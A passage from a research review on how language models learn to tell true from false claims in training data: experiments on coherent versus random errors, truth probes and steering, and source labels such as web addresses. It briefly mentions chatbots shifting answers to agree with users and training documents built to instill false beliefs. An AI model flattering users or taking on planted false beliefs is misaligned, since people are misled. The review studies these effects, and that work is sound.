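Krestnikov first proposed that random errors are easier to discount than coherent ones because training favors the answers a model can compress best. The correct rules of algebra are compact and cover every problem, while the model has to store random errors one by one. If this explanation is right, the model's preference for correct answers should grow gradually as the false system takes longer to describe.

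Two experiments contradicted the prediction. In one, the false solutions to each type of problem used rules chosen at random from a set of one to ten false rules. Going from one rule to ten raised the right answer's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 88%, which fit the theory, but lowered its share against all the false answers from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other experiment, a false rule depended on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. As the table grew, the 86-million-parameter models raised the right answer's share against a single false answer from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all of them fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim of a gradual effect and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a measured mechanism.

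The table experiment also produced the only case tested in which the models favored the right answer over a consistent error. A table with a single number amounts to a single false rule, so the models should have given the right and wrong answers equal shares, but the right answer got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and between 57.5% and 63.0% at the smaller sizes. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of this rule put it at a disadvantage.

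A later experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. The problems were multiplications, and each false answer differed from the true product by one of ten amounts in a fixed table. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount. For example, if the table paired 3 with an error of 7, the false answer would be 7 too large whenever that number ended in 3. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or a sum over all the numbers in the problem, which none of the models learned.

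These models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and followed the newer Qwen3 design. The test problems did not appear in training.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a rule that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7% |
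| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

The first four rows use the same list of possible wrong answers, about 18 per problem, so the number of alternatives can't explain the differences between those rows. In the second row, a fixed rule determined every error, but the models treated these errors much like random ones. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on the model as well as on the error. A stronger model might learn patterns in mistakes that a weaker one would miss, and then reproduce those mistakes more faithfully.

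The shares of 43 to 45% are harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the right answer was still more probable than the false answer that the digit would have selected in the corpus, by about 65 to 35. Of the total probability on listed answers, roughly 43% went to the right one, 23% to that false one, and a third to other false answers, so the models had apparently learned the pattern only in part. The right answer's lower share could reflect a shift towards the false system or simply less confidence in the multiplication, and Krestnikov no longer has the trained models needed to distinguish these explanations. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so their models may not have been equally good at multiplying.

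### The same tests on ordinary text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, dates and numbers with false ones in half of the training text. In the coherent version, each name always had the same replacement, so every mention of Paris might become Lyon. The models ranked the true paragraph above the false one in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, so they again failed to correct a consistent substitution.

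The random version gave 69.5 to 71.5%, but this can't be interpreted as a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes, so a model that only matched frequencies would have favored the correct version in nearly every pair. Using paragraphs with a single replaced item didn't solve this, because that item still had about 2,800 possible substitutes. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct item just 5.6% of the total probability it assigned to all the candidates. The experiment therefore supports the finding about coherent errors on natural text but can't test the finding about random errors.

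Peng and Jin trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text and replaced some of the tokens it had to predict with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They kept the amount of correct text constant. When half of the targets were random, the model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

Frequency matching predicts an increase of about this size. A model that reserves half its probability for noise halves the probability it gives to each real continuation, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its loss. The measured increase was 0.72, so the model seems to have reserved about half its probability for noise. But GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each random token received only about one part in 100,000, and the most probable continuation would nearly always still be a real one. Lower doses do less harm. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training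 data* (2025) found that 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and that 20% did not make training collapse.

False facts on the web are rarely as scattered as random tokens. A wrong birth date could be any of thousands of dates, but a wrong answer about whether vaccines cause a disease can only be "yes". When a question has two possible answers, even wrong guesses agree with each other, so a model loses the protection that scattered errors give it.

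### Style as a clue

Mathematical solutions in these corpora all look alike, so a model can distinguish them only by their content. With real documents, it could also learn to favor styles whose facts other documents tend to support. Li and colleagues tested this in *Formality is Favored*, using the same pretrained model and the same kind of invented biographies as in their newspaper experiment. One version of a person's life appeared in five texts of one style, and the other in five texts of another style. Each fact had only two versions, so comparing them in pairs is fair here.

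| Styles compared | Pairs in which the model favored the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

These are averages over five kinds of fact, and the results varied considerably between them. The model favored the newspaper's version over the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. When the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favored the newspaper's version in 64.8% of pairs, so it wasn't simply matching the style of the test sentences. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in two Chinese models and grew with size among the Pythia models, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

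Since neither version was true, the test measures a tendency to favor newspapers over novels that the model acquired in pretraining, where newspapers presumably agreed with other text more often than novels did. Li and colleagues attribute this tendency to the model's reliance on agreement between texts, which their experiments with invented newspapers also showed. When other texts supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, the newspaper's advantage disappeared.

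The feature can also be unrelated to style. In one test, all biographies came from the same invented newspaper, and only the volume number distinguished the sources. Either the volumes below 1,000 or those above it agreed more often with other texts, and the model learned to favor the more consistent group. When the researchers put newspaper names at the end of each biography, however, the model's activations did not separate the two groups of papers. This makes sense, because in next-token prediction a name at the end cannot help predict the facts before it.

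Later work suggests that style affects learning even without a conflict. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented facts in documents of several styles, and the style changed how well the models answered multiple-choice questions about those facts. But even a clear signal of unreliability can have little effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) began every training document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to instill a false belief. The notice weakened belief in outrageous claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked directly.

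The two studies' results may differ because the biographies contradicted one another, whereas the same false claim followed every notice in the other study's documents. A model could predict the biographies better by learning which papers to expect agreement from, but a model that discounted the claim after a notice would have predicted the next words worse. Training teaches a model to use a cue about reliability only if the cue helps it predict the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can also override credibility when the sources are in a prompt.

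### From small models to real corpora

Krestnikov's largest model has 3.08 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, and it trained on less than half of its corpus. The preference for right answers over random errors may also depend on the model's design. A 413-million-parameter GPT-2-type model gave the right answer a share of 51.2%, barely above chance, while a Qwen3 model of nearly the same size gave it 56.8%. The result for coherent errors, however, held for both designs and at every size, apart from the one exceptional rule.

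The task is probably easier in mathematics than for most facts. Correct solutions all follow the same rules, so each one helps the model learn the others, while random errors have no such support. Isolated facts, such as people's birthplaces, don't follow from one another, so a true claim may have no advantage over a false one except the number and kind of documents that repeat it. This fits the near-equal probabilities that Pham and colleagues found for contradictory biographies. They also looked for attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that specialize in settling such conflicts, and found none that did so in general.

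Next-token training on a pretraining corpus probably copes well with scattered mistakes, such as typing errors in dates, as long as the correct value is reasonably common. It offers little protection against a false claim that many documents repeat in the same form. ACCU also works best when wrong answers differ from one another, so reliability scores would add to what training already does only if they identified accurate sources even where the inaccurate ones agree.

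## How models come to represent truth and falsehood

In many trained models, true and false statements produce measurably different activations, although nobody labeled the training text. But a model can match the frequencies in its corpus without recording which answers are true and which are false. Two explanations for the difference are based on how accurate and inaccurate text is distributed in the corpus. If either is right, a model can estimate how reliable a passage is without outside help.

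### Reading truth from activations

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. To test whether these numbers represent truth, researchers collect statements labeled true or false, such as "The capital city of France is Rome" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, usually the period, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

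A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

$$P(\text{true} \mid \tilde{h}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the list of activations minus its average over the training statements, and $w$ is the list of weights. Fitting the probe changes only $w$, not the language model. If each statement is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the probe is looking for a flat boundary with the true statements on one side and the false ones on the other. The weights point straight across this boundary, so researchers call $w$ a truth direction.

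The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe, with its thousands of weights, could separate true statements from false ones even in an untrained model. They replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals. With the trained parameters, all four scored 1.0, so the separation came from the model's training.

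A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the truth direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. A direction has to pass both tests to count as an internal truth signal.

### The persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model can connect accurate sources through the features they share, and they call the common character of such a group a persona. On this account, the model separates true from false largely by inferring what kind of author wrote the text.

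The model should then show signs of truthfulness before it answers. The researchers gave Alpaca, a small chatbot, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They trained probes to predict from the activations on the question alone whether the answer would be truthful. The best layer reached an F1 score of about 65%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose as the model read more of the question, and activations from the finished answer were only slightly more informative.

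The probe beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it was not just detecting topics that Alpaca handles well. But it may have detected something about the question instead of a persona. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations represent the question's style or a false assumption in it.

They also trained Alpaca further on true or false answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

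| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality cannot teach a model about climate, so the training seems to have selected a way of answering that Alpaca already had. Consistent with this, a quarter of the training examples worked about as well as all of them. Training on ordinary questions did not help.

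The rise from 39% to 74% is weaker evidence for a general truthful persona than it appears. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved by learning to contradict the question. On the separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it by 24 points, so the model clearly carried an untruthful manner over to the new set.

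Joshi and colleagues tested whether the model needs a cluster of truthful authors, using their artificial corpus of equations, in which each operator has a true meaning and a false one. In one version, two of the four simulated authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers fitted probes to predict whether the model's next answer would be truthful, then tested them on other operators. The probes scored higher and more consistently when the corpus had a truthful cluster.

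The two versions also differed in their share of true equations. If the four sets of operators do not overlap, at most about 30% of equations in the second version are true, compared with about half in the first. This could explain part of the difference between the probes.

A further experiment tested the model's own answers. The corpus included seven authors and four operators, but four of the authors never used the fourth operator. With a truthful cluster in the corpus, the model gave the true answer when an author who had been truthful about the other three operators used the fourth. Without the cluster, it tended to give a false answer for the same author. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the most similar author in training, who had used that operator's false meaning. In both versions of the corpus, the model had seen the true meaning of every operator, but only the cluster connected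 the true answers to one another.

### True statements near other true statements

The persona hypothesis requires accurate authors to share recognizable features. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a model can learn to separate true from false without stylistic clues, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

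Each sequence in the artificial corpus has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. One hidden bit, $T$, therefore determines whether the whole sequence is true or false.

The benefit of tracking this bit follows from the loss on the last token. Let $m$ be the number of possible attributes, and assume that it is large. A model that has memorized the correct attributes but ignores $T$ should give the correct one a probability of about $\rho$ and each of the others $(1-\rho)/m$. Its average loss is

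$$-\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

A model that tracks $T$ has no loss on true sequences, because it can predict the correct attribute with certainty. On false sequences it can only guess among $m$ attributes, for a loss of $\ln m$. Its average loss is $(1-\rho)\ln m$. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

which is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty about $T$ itself. The gain is 0.69 when half of the sequences are true, 0.50 when 80% are and 0.056 when 99% are. The model can infer $T$ from the first subject and attribute, since "France, Rome" almost certainly begins a false sequence.

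### How a single layer can separate them

The simplest model in the study has one layer. At each position, it transforms the vectors of the tokens so far, averages the results and adds the average to the current token's vector. It then normalizes the sum by dividing it by its length, so that all vectors end up equally long. Large language models contain similar normalization steps.

Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. The transformations that the model learns are roughly

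$$x \to -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad y \to \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where the $e$ vectors stand for input tokens, the $u$ vectors for possible predictions, and the four coefficients are positive. "France" contributes a negative amount of France and a prediction of Paris. "Paris" contributes a positive amount of France and a prediction against Paris. When the two appear together, these contributions cancel. In "France, Rome", the second token contributes Italy and a prediction against Rome, so nothing cancels. If all four coefficients are 1, the sum has a length of 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false pair.

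A linear probe can't use this difference directly, because the sums for false pairs surround those for true pairs and no flat boundary can separate the two groups. Normalization makes them separable because each vector also contains a fixed component that marks its position in the sequence. Vectors for true pairs are shorter, so dividing by their length leaves this component larger. With coefficients of 1 and the simplest position terms, it is 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false pair, so a boundary between those values separates the groups. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, at the first attribute, their model separates true from false linearly with normalization but not without it.

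The same mechanism changes the prediction for the second subject. After a true pair, the correct attribute scores higher than any other. But after a false pair such as "France, Rome", the unused prediction of Paris ties with the correct attribute for Churchill, and dividing by the greater length shrinks both scores. This makes the model less certain, as it should be when the next attribute is random.

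In a version where training adjusted every part of the model, this ability appeared in two phases. The corpus had 512 subjects, and 99% of its sequences were true. Within 1,000 training steps, the model had memorized the correct attributes, and it predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences. A probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 steps, or a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute after a false pair.

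The separation took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was false. With no false sequences, this version never developed the separation. Small models with a more standard design went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of short English sentences, one type of fact at a time.

### Evidence from Llama and from Wikipedia

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested an ordinary pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. In one layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. Adding three times this difference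 in that layer tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences.

These results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two false sentences also suggest an unreliable author, so the persona hypothesis predicts the same drop. The model might also just be continuing the text's pattern of wrong languages. The steering result shows that the direction affects the output for this type of fact, but it doesn't show how the direction arose in training.

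To look for evidence that false statements cluster in real text, the researchers used a corpus in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. The annotators marked about 2.1% of these events "certain-false". Among pairs of events from the same document, 0.09% were both certain-false, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

The certain-false label marks events that a text says did not happen, not false claims. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge events from the text alone, so a correct sentence such as "the hurricane did not reach land" contains a certain-false event. Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from English Wikipedia, and about a third describe military conflicts. The figures show that an article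 that mentions one event that didn't happen is more likely to mention another.

Even if the label did mean "false", the clustering would be weak. When one event in a document is certain-false, the chance that another is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to 4.3%. By the same entropy calculation as above, learning one event's status would reduce the loss on another's status by about 0.0002, out of a possible 0.10. A longer passage would give a model more evidence, but the bit is far more useful in the artificial corpus, where one false claim guarantees that the next attribute is random.

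Li, Dong and colleagues found that some flight-tracking sites were much more accurate than others, which is better evidence that true claims cluster. If sources differ in accuracy, two claims from the same source are more likely to both be true or both be false than two claims from different sources.

### True, or merely frequent

In the artificial corpus, the true attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often. Wrong attributes are spread randomly and evenly over hundreds of alternatives, so the correct one is easy to identify even if most sequences are false. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe what probes find in real models as consistency with the majority of the training data.

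The same mechanism doesn't necessarily favor the truth when errors are coherent. Suppose every false sequence used the same wrong attribute for each subject. Tracking which of the two systems a sequence follows could still improve a model's predictions, but nothing in the training text would mark one system as true. If 70% of sequences followed the false system, the model would predict attributes from that system by default. Truth discovery has the same ambiguity when it relies only on agreement between sources.

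*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe might pick up what people commonly believe instead of what is true. Most probe studies can't detect this problem because they use statements like "Paris is in France", on which nearly all sources are right. A test can tell the two apart only if it includes statements on which the common belief is wrong.

### Whether truth probes generalize

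A probe that detects truth should work on new kinds of statement, but results have been mixed. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to simple statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements, but up to layer 10 they classified negated ones almost exactly backwards. For example, they classified "Paris is not in Australia" as false, perhaps because Paris and Australia don't belong together. A signal that only compares a subject with its attribute, like the one in the one-layer model, would produce this error. In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. But probes for simple facts transferred poorly to statements that required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

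More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to positive statements on six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but on none for Llama-2-7B. Probes fitted to simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, found that probes generally fail when the task changes.

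Even changes that leave the meaning intact can weaken the separation between true and false statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, changed their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. The less a statement resembled the model's training text, the harder it was to tell true from false. The researchers fitted new probes to the altered statements, so old probes failing on new text can't fully explain the effect. It also occurred for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

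Most probes classify every statement as true or false, but a model may have no information about a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Common probes often labeled these statements true or false with high confidence. A probe with a third category did better, and its directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites. A low truth score may therefore mean that the model lacks information, not that it represents the statement as false.

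*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of truth, including facts about the world, logic and events in fiction. Probes for one type worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when a chatbot changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe fitted to all these situations together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. But steering along it made the model slightly less accurate, while steering along directions specific to one type of truth helped. The general direction separates true from false but doesn't seem to make answers more truthful, so it passes only one of the two tests for an internal truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues' successful steering experiment used only one type of fact.

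The direction can also reverse within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3, then replayed written conversations in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. On questions about those subjects, the probes then scored false answers as more factual than true ones, while their scores on basic science questions hardly changed. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

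Deliberate role-play changed the signal much less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model readily stated outdated beliefs, such as that light travels through an ether. But the training raised the score of these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. More intensive training in a character raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

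If the truth direction mainly encoded who was speaking, adopting Darwin's voice should have moved it further. The model may represent the speaker's views separately from its own stored facts, much as Joshi and colleagues' small model computed both a true and a false answer. The replayed conversations suggest that some contexts also affect the stored facts, but it isn't clear which.

A model may still represent the truth even when a probe fails to find it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers fit a probe while a model is giving the answers it was told to give, the probe cannot distinguish those answers from the truth. A different linear probe may recover the truth.

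### Comparison with truth discovery

The mechanism in the one-layer model resembles truth discovery. ACCU scores sources by how well their claims match the answers it currently accepts. Similarly, the one-layer model compares a passage's first claim with the attributes it has memorized and uses the result to predict the next claim.

Such a check can work after only two claims. Suppose that 80% of passages come from careful authors who are right 95% of the time, and the rest from careless ones who are right 30% of the time. Before seeing any of a passage's claims, a reader should give each a 0.82 chance of being true. After two true claims, the chance that the next is true rises to 0.93. After two false ones, it falls to 0.31. A model that predicted text well would have to make roughly this adjustment, at least for authors it could not identify in other ways.

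Unlike Knowledge-Based Trust, Google's method for scoring websites, this approach needs no software to turn text into triples and no fixed list of predicates. In principle, it can therefore use any claim the model can compare with what it has learned.

But ACCU uses its estimates to give unreliable sources less influence over which answer it accepts, while a language model uses its estimate to predict what the passage will say next. After false claims, this can lead the model to assign the right answer a lower probability. Training still counts every passage equally, including those whose claims conflict with what the model has memorized.

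ACCU also revises its answers once it has better estimates of source accuracy, which is how it can overturn a majority. In the artificial corpus, the model memorizes the most frequent attributes first and then uses them to judge sequences. This resembles the first round of ACCU, in which all sources have equal weight. The corpus cannot be used to test whether a model would later revise a memorized answer, because the most frequent attribute is always correct.

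ACCU keeps an explicit score for each source and gathers evidence about the source from every claim it makes. The one-layer model starts over with each sequence and has no score that anyone could inspect or correct. A larger model could connect separate documents from the same source, but only through something in their text, such as a distinctive style or the site's name.

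## Labelling training documents by source

A source label is text placed before a training document that identifies where the document came from, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model predicts the document's text given the label. Many web pages don't name the site they came from, so without labels a model can't always determine which documents share a source.

A label can make a model better at predicting what a source will say without making the model give that source more weight when it answers without a label. In the earlier example of 30 reference pages and 70 forum pages, a model trained with labels should give the true answer a probability of 0.80 after a reference label and 0.09 after a forum label. But if a user asks the question without a label, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.30 again.

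If the model treated the reference works as more reliable, they would have more influence on this unlabeled answer. If each reference page counted as much as five forum pages, the true answer would get 0.57. Researchers can detect such an effect only if they leave the label out of the test question.

### An experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran such a test on the pretrained model Pythia 2.8B. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings as aliases. For example, "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.

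The training text contained two kinds of example, definitions and question-answer pairs. A definition gave a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias. A question-answer pair used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". The questions covered each person's gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. Definitions and question-answer pairs were separate examples, so a definition could help the model answer a question only if the model had learned that definition.

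The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from the data. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always matched the question-answer pairs, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a mismatched definition might be that "abc" was Socrates, when according to the answers "abc" had lived in the UK.

The second stage introduced new aliases with definitions but no question-answer pairs, and every definition was now correct, whichever tag it had. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing the tags, and the model answered more accurately when the definition had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned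 from later examples.

The model had learned to predict the definitions about equally well under both tags, but differed in how much it used them to answer questions. This gap was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

In the first stage, the model did not learn to completely ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. It did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with no definition.

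### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. It treated them more differently as one became more reliable and the other less so. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, a wrong definition with the reliable tag influenced the model more than a correct definition with the unreliable tag, even though the question-answer pairs contradicted the wrong definition and supported the correct one. A model can therefore also give more weight to a mistake because it comes from a usually reliable source.

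The effect also depended on word order. It was clear when the name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the name came before the alias, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias, and the tags did not affect how well it did on them. This is probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, the effect was weak on ordinary questions and absent on direct ones. Li and colleagues found a similar result when they moved newspaper names to the end of invented biographies.

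The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size, though larger models also know more about famous people, which the task requires. It also appeared in other pretrained models, including LLaMA-2-7B, and in an image classifier. A very small language model trained from scratch on a number task showed it weakly, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier pretraining.

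Larger batches weakened the effect. It practically disappeared when each training update averaged over nearly the whole data set, but the model also became less accurate on every kind of alias. The effect could therefore have faded just because the model learned less well.

The researchers gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. When they trained the model on both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage result is hard to explain, but it suggests that the first stage may have made the model use definitions with either familiar tag less, and those with the unreliable tag least. If pretraining worked the same way, a model might learn more from an unfamiliar site than from one with a good record.

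### Possible mechanisms

Training on an example moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. If the step size is $\eta$, a small step on a definition $D$ changes the loss on a related question $Q$ by about

$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_Q \cdot \nabla L_D$$

where the gradients $\nabla L_Q$ and $\nabla L_D$ are lists of how each loss changes with each parameter. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without getting any better at the question.

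Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how closely the gradients from definitions and questions aligned during the first stage, using examples that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers suggest that training in small batches favors parameter settings where gradients from different examples agree, and that such agreement is easier to achieve when definitions and answers are consistent. This explanation would fit the batch-size result, but they don't consider the cause settled.

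The model might instead store definitions differently depending on their tag and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. To look for evidence of this, the researchers fitted linear probes to the model's activations as it processed questions. For the standard word order, the probes could not detect which tag an alias's definition had used, or even whether the alias had a definition, so the model probably doesn't use a stored tag when it answers. A label could therefore change what a model learns without creating an internal truth signal that a probe could find.

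### Reliable means consistent

The aliases were invented, so nothing outside the training data made these definitions true. A tag was reliable if its definitions agreed with the question-answer pairs. In a real corpus, a source that agrees with other text is accurate only if that text is accurate.

Suppose each question on a subject has two possible answers, and 70% of pages give the wrong one. A source that is right 90% of the time agrees with a random page on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of questions, while a source that is right 10% of the time agrees on 66%. A model that learned which sources to trust from agreement on this subject alone would favor the worse source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

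The better source could still have a good record on other subjects. Suppose that 70% of pages are right on nine subjects out of ten and wrong on the tenth. Across all ten, the better source agrees with a random page 63% of the time and the worse one 37%. If the model learned one record per label, it might then absorb more from the better source on the tenth subject too. The experiment's second stage doesn't show whether the difference would be enough to change an answer, because each new alias had only one definition and nothing contradicted it.

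### Web addresses in pretraining

Labels may also affect what a model memorizes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest came from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most never appeared. This filler reduced the information the models stored about the repeated people by a factor of up to 20. When a special token opened each useful biography, the reduction was only twofold, and when those people also appeared 300 times each, there was no reduction.

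Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph. But their useful biographies were repeated more often than the filler and were no more accurate, so by this standard an often-repeated falsehood would also count as useful.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put real web addresses before documents in ordinary pretraining. Their method, MeCo, adds each document's domain name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of training. The model is trained to predict the document but not the address. The last 10% of training uses documents without addresses, so that the model also works without them. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 56.7% for MeCo and 55.7% for standard training.

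MeCo reached 56.7% with 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion needed by a standard model with the same 1.6 billion parameters. It also raised the average at three other model sizes, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same result, 56.7%. A label can therefore help in this way even if it has no meaning, as long as it shows which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups of documents, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models seemed to, or may only organize the corpus better without learning which groups are good.

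A user can also put a readable address in the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried this on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without giving the model any worked examples. The model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also helped. In tests with five worked examples, they raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the standard model's by only 0.1 points.

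Changing the web address in the prompt changes what kind of page the model predicts. This effect shows that the model has learned to associate addresses with different sorts of text, but not that it gave more weight to claims from Fact Monster than to claims from 4chan during training.

Developers have since used labels in training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes a label that gives each document's content type, language, subject area and source. The model first learns to predict both the label and the document, then only the document. The stated aim is for the model to learn faster from the same data.

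### When labels help and when they hurt

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving them for the end. With full web addresses as labels, the model reached the same benchmark average after 60 billion tokens as standard training did after 100 billion.

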